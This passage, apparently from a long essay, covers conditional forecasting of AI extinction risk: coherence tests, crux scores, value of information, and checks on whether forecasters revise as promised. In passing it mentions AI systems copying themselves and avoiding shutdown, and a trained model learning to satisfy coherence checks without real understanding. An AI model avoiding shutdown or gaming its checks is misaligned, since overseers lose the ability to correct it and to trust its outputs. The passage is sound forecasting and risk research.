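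*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found an even closer match in newer models. Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models how likely a stock's return the next day was to fall within various ranges, then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. One model gave 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the combined range. A trader who bought a third of a unit of each neighbouring range and sold a third of a unit of the combined range would make about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock did.

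The guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100 between the models, while their Brier scores ran only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models still ranked in much the same order by coherence as by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. Some models had training data from after the period in question, and a model that had memorised what the stocks did would look both accurate and coherent.

Andrews and Sarkar also found that models were less coherent on questions that linked two stocks or several days, and that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports more favorable results, that most models already deal reliably with mutually exclusive and nested outcomes, perhaps because these relationships are simpler than those in a conditional tree. None of these newer results comes from conditional forecasts about a distant outcome. *ForecastBench-Sim*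 lists checks of a model's answers under different conditions as future work.

The link between coherence and accuracy may also weaken once people start training models to be coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a penalty for incoherence that developers could use in training. The penalty might improve forecasts, but Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without learning anything about the world. Human forecasters can also satisfy the checks this way, by adjusting their probabilities in a spreadsheet.

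### Which number should change?

Finding an inconsistency doesn't show which number is wrong. The person in the earlier example puts extinction at 0.1%, the condition at 5%, and extinction at 10% if the condition occurs. They could raise the overall risk to just over 0.5%, cut the probability of the condition to just under 1%, or cut the conditional forecast to just under 2%. Any one of these changes would make the numbers consistent, but they reflect very different opinions about AI.

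Forecasters usually find it easiest to change the number they have thought about least. The superforecasters had already debated AI risk at length with people who disagreed with them, and the survey asked for their overall probability of extinction first. Many of the conditions were new to them. A respondent may well keep the familiar 0.1% and lower the new conditional forecast until the two are consistent, even though the question was meant to find out whether the condition should change the respondent's view of the risk. McCaslin and colleagues don't say which numbers people changed. In the sixteen-scenario survey, which showed people the total that their detailed answers implied, two of the seven ended up with a much higher overall figure.

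*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes how to find the coherent set of probabilities closest to a set that conflicts with itself. This kind of repair can treat all the answers alike, including the overall probability. But the closest coherent set isn't necessarily the most accurate, since one of the original numbers may have been carefully researched and another a guess.

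Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several ways to repair inconsistencies in forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which could search the news. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every inconsistency but improved the average Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking another language model, without special training, to fix the inconsistencies also removed them all but made the score 4% worse. The best method trained a small model to read the reasoning behind each forecast before adjusting the numbers. It left some inconsistencies but improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%.

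Their checks covered opposites, sets of exclusive outcomes and nested outcomes, but not conditional forecasts, though the result makes sense for those too. If a forecaster's rationale for P(U|c) cites three comparable events and their rationale for P(c) is "seems unlikely", P(c) is the natural one to reconsider. An organiser who collects only the numbers can't tell which one to reconsider.

Prompting people to revise also erases evidence of how coherent their first answers were. A respondent who needed correcting on ten questions and one who needed none will both end with coherent answers, so the final data can't be used to give more weight to the second. Saving the first set of answers would take almost no effort.

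### Errors that fit together

A forecaster can be coherent and completely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No trader can guarantee a profit by betting against this person, though nearly any trader would expect to make one. A less extreme example is a forecaster who gives an arms treaty a 10% chance, puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% with the treaty and 5% without it, and correctly calculates an overall risk of 4.6%. These forecasts would be just as coherent if the forecaster had the treaty's effect backwards and it would really increase the risk.

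Coherence tests also miss errors that affect every branch. If a forecaster multiplies P(U), P(U|c) and P(U|not c) by ten, both sides of the equation grow tenfold and still match. Someone who overestimates how quickly AI will improve may exaggerate the danger in every branch of a tree without making it any less coherent. On average, the experts in FRI's study put the risk of extinction 67 times as high as the superforecasters did, but every member of both groups could pass every test in this section.

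## What does a crux score measure?

People with coherent forecasts can still disagree as much as the experts and superforecasters did. A crux is a question whose answer would change their minds, and a crux score measures how far they expect the answer to move their forecasts. The score uses only probabilities that forecasters have already given, so it can be calculated without waiting to see whether the condition occurs.

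### Value of information

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain tomorrow, learns that it is raining today, and moves to 70%. The forecaster now thinks that 40% was a poor forecast and would expect a worse log score from keeping it than from switching to 70%. The difference between the two expected scores is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) of the new forecast from the old one:

KL = P(U|c) × ln(P(U|c) / P(U)) + P(not U|c) × ln(P(not U|c) / P(not U))

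The calculation averages the logarithms of the factors by which the outcomes' probabilities have changed, weighting each logarithm by the outcome's new probability. If today is wet, this gives 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18. If today is dry, the forecaster moves from 40% to 20%, and the same calculation gives about 0.09.

The value of information (VOI) is the average of the two divergences, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is:

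VOI = P(c) × KL if c occurs + P(not c) × KL if c fails

With a 40% chance of rain today, this comes to about 0.13. A question therefore scores well if the forecaster thinks its answer is reasonably likely to change their forecast a lot.

VOI is hard to compare between people, because someone who is already nearly certain has little left to learn. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a man who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million. To be consistent, he can give at most a one in a thousand chance to ever learning something that raises his estimate to 0.1%. They therefore divide VOI by the entropy of U, which is the most that any information could be worth to that forecaster:

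Entropy = −P(U) × ln P(U) − P(not U) × ln P(not U)

The maximum value of information (VOI) is how much the forecaster's log score would improve, on average, if an oracle told them whether U will happen. For a 40% chance of rain, it is about 0.67, and learning today's weather is worth 19% of that. This share is called the percentage of maximum VOI (POM VOI).

The other forecaster in the rain example, who says 40% whatever happens today, scores zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a collection of data and code from a study of disagreements about AI, includes a similar case. A person called Eve sees a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. If the attack happened, she would still put the chance of catastrophe at 3%, so the question has no value to her.

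### The answer worth 25%

A single number can matter a lot, as the boldest superforecaster's answers about AI shutting people out show. This forecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% overall and 10% if the condition occurred, and gave the condition a 0.5% chance of occurring.

If the condition occurs, the divergence is 0.367, and multiplying by the condition's 0.5% chance gives 0.00183. If it doesn't occur, the divergence is 0.00015, and multiplying by 99.5% barely changes that. The total VOI is 0.00198. Dividing this by 0.00791, the entropy of a 0.1% forecast, gives a POM VOI of 25%, as McCaslin and colleagues report. More than 90% of this score comes from the case where the condition occurs, which the respondent thought had a 0.5% chance.

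The next table changes only the respondent's P(U|c). Every row is coherent.

| Extinction if the condition occurs | Implied extinction if it fails | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1005% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.095% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 0.075% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 25% |
| 20% | 0% | 68% |

An answer of 1% would already have been a dramatic claim, since it makes extinction ten times as likely as before, but it would have scored 0.9% instead of 25%. The first row is also odd, because the score would have been close to zero if the respondent had thought the condition would rule out extinction. Removing a risk of 0.1% hardly changes the forecast. When the initial forecast is this low, an unlikely condition can score high only if it would make extinction more likely.

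This one answer decided which question came first. The eight superforecasters' average score for the condition was 3.55%, the highest of any 2030 question. If the bold respondent had said 1% instead of 10%, the average would have been about 0.5%, and the question would have dropped to fifth of eight. By the respondent's own estimate, the 10% forecast has a 99.5% chance of never being scored.

McCaslin and colleagues considered whether the answer was a slip, such as a misplaced decimal point, and concluded that it looked genuine. They also defend using an ordinary average, because one unusual person among eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is a fair reason to keep the answer but a weak one for letting it determine how the questions rank, since eight people are too few to show whether the faction is an eighth of all superforecasters or one in a thousand.

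The researchers also tried rescaling the scores to each respondent's own average and spread, which stops one person's extreme score from dominating. The question about extinction-level pathogens then came first for 2030. No individual's score for it exceeded 5.2%, but it was the question respondents most agreed was informative. In simulations that resampled the data, the question about AI shutting people out still won 83% of its comparisons, against 75% for pathogens. This offers limited reassurance, because if the simulations drew eight people at random with replacement, the bold respondent would have appeared in about two thirds of them.

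### Interview questions against popular ones

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether their long interviews produced better questions than forecasting platforms already had. They compared the questions from their interviews with ten AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, a prediction market site, chosen mainly for how many people had forecast them. The superforecasters rated both sets.

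The interview questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty). Nine of the thirteen interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Questions about AI films and about language models playing chess scored 0.00%. Among questions with deadlines between 2040 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

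Changing the bold respondent's 10% to 1% would lower the 2030 average for the interview questions by about a third, but they would still be around six times as informative as the popular ones. The comparison gave the interview questions some advantage, because most of them had passed a filter that favoured high scores, while the platform questions were chosen by popularity. People also forecast on platform questions because they find them interesting in themselves, so questions written to be informative about extinction should score higher. The randomly picked question about AI buying goods autonomously scored 0.02%, lower than most of the popular questions.

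The study gives much less support to the ranking within the interview set. After McCaslin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference between individual questions was statistically significant in either group. Among the superforecasters, every corrected p-value was 1.

For the experts, the deadlines mattered more than the individual questions. Their average score was 0.63% for questions with a 2030 deadline and 5.9% for later ones. The difference was significant (p = 0.043) and persisted after removing any one question or respondent. This makes it harder to settle the argument soon, because the experts expect to learn least from the questions that will resolve first. Their highest-scoring question, at nearly 15%, was whether there will be no aligned AGI by 2070. The superforecasters' score for the same question was 0.37%.

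### The same people, two months later

The scores also changed between the one-minute filtering round and the main survey. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between people's scores in the two rounds was 0.03, or practically zero. Every respondent scored the question about deep learning revenue at zero in the filtering round, but it came second in the main survey.

The bold respondent's scores changed as much as anybody's. Their score for AI shutting people out rose from 1.8% in the first round to 25% in the second, though the wording of the question was the same. Their score for the pathogen question fell from 43% to 1.2%, which is easier to excuse because the question was only half finished when they first saw it. If the researchers had stopped after the first round, pathogens would have ranked first for 2030 and AI shutting people out fourth.

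For questions with later deadlines, the correlation was 0.99. Five of the eight superforecasters had individual correlations of at least 0.9. But one person gave an extreme answer in both rounds to the question about AI killing a million people, and a single repeated extreme can produce a very high correlation by itself. For the lower-scoring questions, the correlation was only 0.1 to 0.4.

Some of the changes may come from having more time to think, and answers that took 20 minutes deserve more trust than answers that took one. But a person who moves from 1.8% to 25% on the same question has not yet settled how much that question matters to them.

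Other people were no better at guessing which questions would matter. Colleagues stood in for the experts during filtering, and their ratings of the 2030 questions had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own scores. Their ratings of the later questions predicted the experts' scores moderately well. This suggests that organisers who want to know someone's cruxes need to ask that person, preferably twice, rather than rely on a colleague.

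### Would the answer bring two people together?

VOI concerns one person. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how far a crux would reduce the disagreement between two people. To measure their current disagreement, McCaslin and colleagues ask how much each would gain in expected log score by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. For two people a and b, adding the two gains gives

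D = KL(a's forecast from b's) + KL(b's forecast from a's)

The same calculation gives their disagreement if the crux occurs and if it fails. Then

VOD = D now − (P(c) × D if c occurs + P(not c) × D if c fails)

The two people usually disagree about P(c) too, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. If one says 80% (odds of 4 to 1) and the other 20% (1 to 4), the compromise is even odds, or 50%. A positive VOD means the two should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative VOD means they should expect to disagree more. Dividing VOD by their current disagreement gives the percentage of that disagreement the crux should remove.

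An invented example shows where a positive value comes from. A worried person puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic at 1%, a gap of 19 percentage points. The worried person thinks the crux is 80% likely, and would move to 22% if it occurs and 12% if it fails. The sceptic thinks it is 20% likely, and would move to 4% if it occurs and 0.25% if it fails. The gap would shrink to 18 points if the crux occurs and 11.75 if it fails, an average of 14.9. It shrinks because either outcome surprises one of them, and the surprised person moves further.

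Now suppose they agree that the crux has a 50% chance. Each person's two revised forecasts must then average to their current forecast, so the gap between them must also average to 19 points, as long as the worried person stays the more worried. The answer may bring them closer, but they can't both expect it to. The same is true of the Kullback-Leibler version. If two coherent people agree on how likely a crux is, its VOD can't be positive, however much each would learn from the answer.

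### The search for cruxes about AI

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spend eight weeks looking for such questions (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The participants forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included extinction and a collapse of civilisation lasting a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.1% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

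One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR or a similar group would report, by 2030, that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics were unmoved by theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would worry them. The worried group said that several more years of progress without one would reassure them. The median pair of a worried participant and a sceptic were 22.7 percentage points apart and could expect the answer to narrow the gap to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. This was the largest expected narrowing for any question.

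The Forecasting Research Institute's suggested explanation is that if a single question could be expected to greatly reduce a large disagreement, the people concerned would already disagree less. The long horizon also matters, because events by 2030 are unlikely to settle a disagreement that spans four centuries. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. But the median worried participant said AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450.

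Individuals had stronger cruxes than pairs did. At least half of the participants in each group had a question worth 5% to 10% or more of an oracle's answer. As an example, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a crux occurring at 20%. Their forecast would fall to 6.2% if the crux occurs and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't, giving a POM VOI of about 5%. So even a question that could cut a person's forecast of catastrophe by three quarters leaves 95% of their uncertainty in place, on average.

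The two groups' best questions were mostly different. The worried group's tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The much-debated near-term economic effects of AI were not strong cruxes for either group.

### What the scores are good for

A crux score gives a reason to choose one forecasting question over another before any of them has resolved. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that forecasting tournaments should reward people for finding early warning signs, and not only for predicting events that others have picked. Crux scores are one way to do this, at least for people who trust the forecasters doing the rating. For example, an organiser who wants to learn about extinction could use them to avoid paying for careful forecasts about AI films.

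A crux score can also show what an opinion depends on. The bold respondent seems unworried about AI, with an overall estimate of 0.1%, but that estimate depends on their belief that AI will almost certainly not shut people out on this scale in the next few years. If they accepted the other superforecasters' average of 18% for the condition and kept both conditional forecasts, their overall probability of extinction would be 0.18 × 10% + 0.82 × 0.05%, or about 1.8%, which is 18 times what they said. Both the reviewer and the respondent now know which belief to examine.

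The Forecasting Research Institute has been exploring a measure like this, called "counterpart credences". It would show how far one group should expect its forecast to move if the other group were right about a crux's probability.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post based on work with Rajashree Agrawal, goes further and proposes that people build their own trees of cruxes and then forecast on each other's. Two people may disagree because they divide the world up differently. For instance, one may treat two questions about government as nearly the same, since both depend on whether institutions are competent, while the other thinks each matters separately. Giving them both a ready-made list of cruxes would hide this difference.

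The post describes a small trial at Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference. Half the participants wrote crux questions for a hard long-range question, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half rated them without knowing who or what had written them. On average, questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 scored higher than those written by people. This was one informal session with an old model, but it suggests that finding cruxes doesn't have to involve the hour-long interviews and teams of question writers that made the conditional trees study laborious.

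### Being moved for no good reason

According to its description, *voivod*, the Forecasting Research Institute's software for calculating these scores, evaluates forecasting questions and not the forecasts themselves. Readers who see a high score next to a respondent's name can easily mistake it for a rating of that person's forecasts.

The two engineers who forecast floods below dams show how a bad forecast can get a high score. If both think the gates have a 1% chance of opening, the one who put the flood risk with open gates at 15% gets a POM VOI of 0.04%, and the one who said 95% gets 5.7%. An engineer who knew the true risk of 20% would get 0.13%. The engineer who is wrong by 75 percentage points has a score about 150 times that of the one who is wrong by 5. By their own estimates, the engineer who said 95% would learn a lot from hearing that the gates had opened, but they would then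 evacuate the valley because of a bad model.

A low score is just as ambiguous. Eve could have a VOI of zero because she studied cyberattacks carefully and concluded that a deadly one would be little evidence about the risk of catastrophe, or because she never thought about the connection.

A crux can change someone's mind without being evidence about AI. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, one highly informative question for each group was whether their peers would change their minds about the risk. The researchers think the likelier explanation is that people trust their peers' reasoning and would assume that new information had persuaded them. But people may also follow their peers for the sake of agreement, and the score would be equally high. If everyone in a group is waiting for the others to change their minds, very little evidence could start a large shift.

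How a study handles inconsistent answers also affects its scores. McCaslin and colleagues calculated P(U|not c) from the respondent's other numbers, so a change in the overall forecast could not add to the score. The post based on work with Agrawal uses all four numbers from the respondent and treats any inconsistency as information, since thinking about the crux may have changed the forecaster's mind. Suppose somebody gives U a 10% chance, then considers a crux and says 13% whether or not it occurs. The answer to the crux makes no difference to this person's forecast, yet the formula gives the crux a POM VOI of 1.4%, slightly more than the pathogen question scored among the superforecasters. Thinking about the crux was useful, but an organiser would waste money by paying to find out the answer.

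Adding up scores causes another problem. If evaluators find AI systems that seek power, AI can probably also write and deploy other AI systems by itself. Someone who has learned the first fact has less to learn from the second, so two cruxes that score 5% each may together score much less than 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how their cruxes were related, and the Forecasting Research Institute says it therefore doesn't know how people would update if several occurred at once.

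Rare but serious warnings also score low, because VOI weights each change of mind by its probability. If someone puts the probability of extinction at 1% and would raise it to 20% after an event with a one in 10,000 chance, that event's POM VOI is less than 0.1%. A low score is sensible when deciding what to research this year, but a government deciding which warning signs to monitor might still want to include the event. The Institute has suggested a separate search for such "red and green flags", meaning events that would greatly raise or lower one side's estimate even if they are very unlikely.

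None of the superforecasters could have been aiming for a high POM VOI, because McCaslin and colleagues devised the measure after collecting the forecasts. That protection would disappear if platforms began to reward forecasters for high scores. The bold respondent could have raised their score from 25% to 68% by changing 10% to 20%, with almost no risk of being penalized for the exaggeration. Paying question writers according to other people's ratings would be safer, although the raters would still need a reason to be careful about branches they don't expect to occur.

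*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* states that watching for early signs helps only if the events are real precursors of the disaster. The superforecasters said they would multiply their probability of extinction by 2.5 on average if revenue from deep learning doubled every two years until 2030, while the experts said 1.2. The superforecasters' higher multiplier gives the question a higher score among them, but which multiplier is nearer the truth depends on how commercial growth affects the danger. Somebody would have to examine the forecasters' reasons to find that out.

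## Do forecasters revise as they said they would when the condition fails?

When a condition fails, the forecast that depended on it lapses. If the condition mattered to the ultimate question, its failure should also change the forecaster's forecast of that question. The size of that change can be calculated from the numbers they gave earlier.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a war between two countries in the next ten years at 10%. They think it 60% likely that the governments will break off talks this year, and say that the chance of war would then be 15%. The chance that talks break off and war follows is therefore 60% × 15%, or 9%. That leaves a 1% chance that the talks continue and war still happens. Since the talks have a 40% chance of continuing, the forecaster has committed themselves, perhaps without noticing, to a 2.5% chance of war if they do (1% ÷ 40%).

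If the talks do continue, a judge can check the forecast for a breakdown by asking again for the chance of war. An answer near 2.5% suggests that the forecaster meant what they said. If they say 8% instead, and nothing else has happened to change their mind, then the original 10% chance of war and 60% chance of a breakdown imply an 11.3% chance of war after a breakdown. The forecaster may never have quite believed the 15% they gave.

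### How large the revision should be

Rearranging the total-probability formula gives the size of the promised change:

P(U) − P(U|not c) = (P(c) / P(not c)) × (P(U|c) − P(U))

In the example, this is 1.5 times 5 points, or 7.5 points. If the forecaster had thought a breakdown only 5% likely and kept the other two numbers, the chance of war should fall from 10% to 9.7% when the talks continue. With a 1% chance of a breakdown, it should fall to 9.95%. Most people would round both answers to 10%, so a judge couldn't tell a forecaster who had revised correctly from one who had ignored the news.

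People's forecasts also drift by much more than this. Two of the superforecasters in FRI's study of conditional trees roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction between the main survey and the follow-up, even though no condition's deadline had passed. The follow-through test is therefore useful mainly for conditions the forecaster thought fairly likely, and weakest for the dramatic, improbable ones that most often go unscored.

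The judge also has to compare the new forecast with the right earlier one. A condition with a deadline usually fails gradually, as time runs out. If the talks are equally likely to collapse in any month, six quiet months cut the chance of a breakdown in the rest of the year from 60% to 37%, and the forecaster's probability of war should already have fallen to about 7.1%. By late December it should be close to 2.5%. A judge who compared forecasts from 30 December and 2 January would see almost no change and might wrongly conclude that the forecaster had ignored the result. The judge can also check in June, before the deadline, whether the forecast is falling.

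### Tetlock's reputational bets

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts in a similar way for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, and called their commitments "reputational bets". Jason Collins explains the benchmark in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each expert estimates how likely an event is if their view of the world is right, and how likely it is if that view is wrong. Together with the expert's initial confidence in the view, these estimates determine how confident they should be in it after learning whether the event happened.

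Take an invented expert who is 80% sure that a country's president is a genuine reformer. The expert gives a 90% chance of free elections within five years if that is right, and 30% if it is wrong. If no free elections take place, Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 36%

so the expert should go from fairly confident to doubtful. If free elections do take place, confidence should rise to 92%.

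Tetlock found that experts moved less than this, and that the size of the shortfall depended on their style of thinking. He borrowed Isaiah Berlin's labels of "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones and criticise their own views more. According to Steve LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, when their forecasts were wrong, foxes made 59% of the change that Bayes's rule required and hedgehogs made 19%. When their forecasts were right, foxes made 60% and hedgehogs 80%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

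Applied to the invented expert, who starts at 80%, those percentages give:

| Confidence afterwards | Free elections | No free elections |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes's rule | 92% | 36% |
| Typical fox | 87% | 54% |
| Typical hedgehog | 90% | 72% |

The fox revises too little in both directions. The expert's own estimates imply a 78% chance of free elections, so the fox's average confidence afterwards is 80%, the same as before. It should be the same, because people can't coherently expect evidence to move them in a particular direction on average. The hedgehog's average is 86%, so a hedgehog who makes a series of such bets will tend to grow surer of the big idea even if the results are as mixed as they expected.

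LeCompte also reports that experts generally forecast as though their own view were certain to be right. The invented expert would therefore announce a 90% chance of free elections instead of 78%, ignoring the 20% chance of being wrong about the president. An organiser who collected only the announced forecast would not see this omission and could not calculate how much the expert should revise.

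### "The conditions were never met"

Experts who didn't revise usually had an explanation, and Tetlock sorted these explanations into seven "belief system defenses". An expert might object that the test was unfair, blame an improbable outside shock, or say that the forecast almost came true or would come true later. Some said that politics is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast, or that they had made the right mistake, since erring the other way would have been worse. Others blamed bad luck. Hedgehogs used these defences more than foxes did.

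One way to object that a test was unfair is to claim that the conditions for the prediction were never met. For example, an economist predicts that a country will grow quickly if its government carries out market reforms. The country stagnates, and the economist says the government never really carried them out. This may be true, in which case a forecasting platform would annul the forecast.

But an economist who says the reforms never happened is then committed to their other forecast, the one for a country without reforms. Similarly, someone who says the talks were never broken off can't be faulted for the 15%, but should now forecast 2.5%. Tetlock's experts could avoid being held to a second forecast when nobody had specified in advance what would count as meeting the condition, or what they expected if it failed.

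A near miss can also be a good reason to revise less than promised, because the 2.5% is an average over all the ways the talks might continue. Suppose the forecaster's 40% chance that the talks continue consists of a 10% chance that the governments nearly break them off, which would leave the risk of war at 7%, and a 30% chance that the talks go smoothly, which would leave it at 1%. The weighted average is 2.5%. If one delegation walks out and returns the next morning, the forecaster can reasonably say 7% instead of 2.5%.

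The same forecaster must then say 1% when the talks go smoothly. Over many failed conditions, the revisions should average out to what the forecaster promised, so someone who finds a near miss every time is making excuses. Tetlock's hedgehogs claimed near misses for themselves but didn't accept them from their rivals.

Tetlock devoted a chapter to the hedgehogs' side. According to LeCompte, Tetlock accepts that people may reasonably demand strong evidence before giving up an established belief. But a person who is only being careful should still respond more to good evidence than to poor evidence, and hedgehogs responded less than foxes to the quality of the evidence. Tetlock also tried giving forecasters partial credit for near misses. This helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but they matched the foxes' accuracy only when he made the credit implausibly large.

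These results favor the foxes, but Tetlock also found that experts came to think scenarios likelier after imagining them in detail, and that foxes were more susceptible to this than hedgehogs. Their probabilities for all the alternatives could then add up to well over 100%. An interview that asks someone to picture a breakdown in talks may have the same effect. If the forecaster would ordinarily have given the breakdown 50% and the risk of war after it 12%, the implied forecast for continuing talks would have been 8% instead of 2.5%. A forecaster who later says 8% would then be departing from an implied forecast that the interview had distorted.

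The organiser can reduce this risk by calculating the implied number immediately and asking, "Would you really drop to 2.5%?" A forecaster who says no can correct the numbers before anyone knows how the talks go. The organiser should also keep the answers in writing, because Tetlock's experts remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and their rivals' as less accurate.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, propose that rival schools of thought negotiate reputational bets and keep "Lakatosian scorecards" to encourage both sides to honour them. The name refers to the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who distinguished scientific programmes that predict new facts from those that are only revised to explain away failures. Rivals have a good reason to close each other's loopholes,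 so they may be better than a neutral organiser at settling beforehand which excuses will count.

### Asking again in 2030

For AI, McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their participants again once the 2030 conditions have resolved. They would ask for a new probability of extinction by 2100 and check whether it is close to the probability implied by their earlier conditional trees. They admit that nobody knows whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate, and that there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask for them.

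The revenue condition offers the clearest check on the superforecasters. If deep learning revenue stops doubling every two years, someone with their average views should lower their estimate of extinction risk from 0.25% to about 0.07%, while someone with the experts' average views would go only from 16.8% to 16.1%. The superforecasters' promised reduction is proportionally large, but two of them have already raised their estimates by a similar factor, so one person's revision wouldn't prove much. Averaging several people's revisions would help a little.

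All eight conditions will also have resolved by the time of the new survey, but most of the promises concern one condition at a time. If revenue falls short but AI shuts many people out of elections, the two promises would move the forecast in opposite directions, and the original answers don't show how to combine them. The sixteen-scenario survey partly solves this for the seven superforecasters who took it. Two of its four conditions, on AI shutting people out and on extinction-level pathogens, have 2030 deadlines. Both fail in four of the sixteen scenarios. Averaging a person's extinction forecasts in those four, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, gives that person's promised forecast if neither happens.

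FRI could try the test on its biosecurity study now, without waiting until 2030, because AI has arguably already met the condition about the virology test. It could ask the same experts whether they have raised their forecasts of an epidemic to 1.5%, as the median expert said they would. Some might give a lower figure because of the later laboratory experiment with novices, which would be a sensible reason.

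FRI has also run a conditional trees experiment on baseball games, which McCaslin and colleagues suggest examining alongside the AI results. Because there are many games and each ends within hours, researchers could check whether people revised their forecasts as they said they would, then compare both the planned and actual revisions with the results. People who follow through on baseball won't necessarily do so on extinction, where they are far more invested in their opinions. But if they don't follow through on baseball, they probably won't on AI either.

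### Other news

Other events between the promise and the revision can make it unclear whether a forecaster kept the promise. Suppose the talks continue, but a general seizes power in one of the countries and the forecaster moves from 10% to 5% instead of the promised 2.5%. They may have revised as promised and then raised the forecast because of the coup, or they may have ignored the coup and moved only two thirds of the way to 2.5%.

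A second forecaster can help separate the two. Suppose this person also started at 10% but said the talks made no difference, and now says 14% because of the coup. The first forecaster should then be at 6.5% if the coup adds the same 4 points for both people, or at 3.5% if it multiplies the risk by 1.4 for both. An answer of 5% falls between these figures and would suggest that the first forecaster revised as promised, whereas 12% would not. The comparison depends on both people interpreting the coup similarly, which is far from certain when they disagree about the talks.

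Asking for new conditional forecasts shortly before the deadline leaves less time for other news, but by then the condition has usually become unlikely, so the change forecasters say they would make if it failed is tiny. The best conditions for this test stay uncertain until the last moment and then resolve all at once, like a close vote in parliament or a court ruling, but few conditions in AI risk trees are like that.

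When the forecaster is a language model, researchers can exclude all other news. They can ask the model for the three probabilities, then tell a fresh copy only that the condition failed and ask it the ultimate question. The fresh copy can't see the earlier answers and repeat them, as a person with good notes could. In a survey of people, the organiser should ask for the new forecasts before showing anyone their old numbers.

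### A promise kept about the wrong number

Revising as promised doesn't make a forecast about the branch that didn't occur accurate, just as the flood engineers' good record with closed gates didn't make their forecasts for open gates accurate. A third forecaster who put the risk of war at 40% if the talks broke down and 2.5% otherwise might start with an overall estimate of 25%. When the talks continue, this forecaster drops to 2.5% as promised, like the first forecaster, but by a much larger step.

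Failing to revise as promised can even be a good sign. A forecaster who spends the year reading about earlier negotiations might realise that breakdowns seldom matter and that 15% was too high. When the talks continue, they say 8% and fail the test, although they now have a better idea of what would have happened if the talks had broken down. A judge would have to read their reasons to give them credit for this.

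## Can reviewers judge the rationale for an unrealised branch?

When a forecast's condition never occurs, the forecast can't be tested against an outcome, but reviewers can still examine the forecaster's written reasons. They can check whether the facts are true, whether the sources support them, whether the arithmetic is correct and whether the forecaster considered the condition at all.

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer the same question. The condition is that somebody steals the weights of a leading lab's best AI model by the end of 2028. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy.) The outcome is an AI-assisted cyberattack that causes more than $10 billion of damage by the end of 2030. Both put the risk at 20% if there is no theft.

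Ana raises the probability to 35% if there is a theft. She writes, "AI models get better at hacking every year, and companies are slow to fix security holes. The labs' safeguards will block most criminals but not all of them. A theft would make all this worse."

Ben raises it to 25%. He writes, "The most likely thief is a spy agency, which would keep the model to itself and leave the risk at 20%. But there is a one in four chance that criminals get it. They could use it without the lab's safeguards, so in that case I would double the risk to 40%."

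Ben's figure follows from his reasons, since 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%. Ana mostly restates the case for expecting a big attack whether or not a theft occurs. Only her last sentence is specific to the theft, and she never explains why a theft adds 15 points.

### Six tests from history

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for arguments about what would have happened if history had gone differently. The tests don't require knowing the outcome of the unrealised branch, because historians never see it either.

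| Test | What the reviewer asks | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Are the condition and the outcome specific? | She doesn't describe the theft | He names the likely thieves and what they would do |
| Compatibility | Would the background assumptions still hold if the condition occurred? | No, because a thief can bypass the safeguards she relies on | Yes |
| Minimal rewriting | Does the imagined history change as little as possible? | Impossible to tell | It needs one security failure at one lab |
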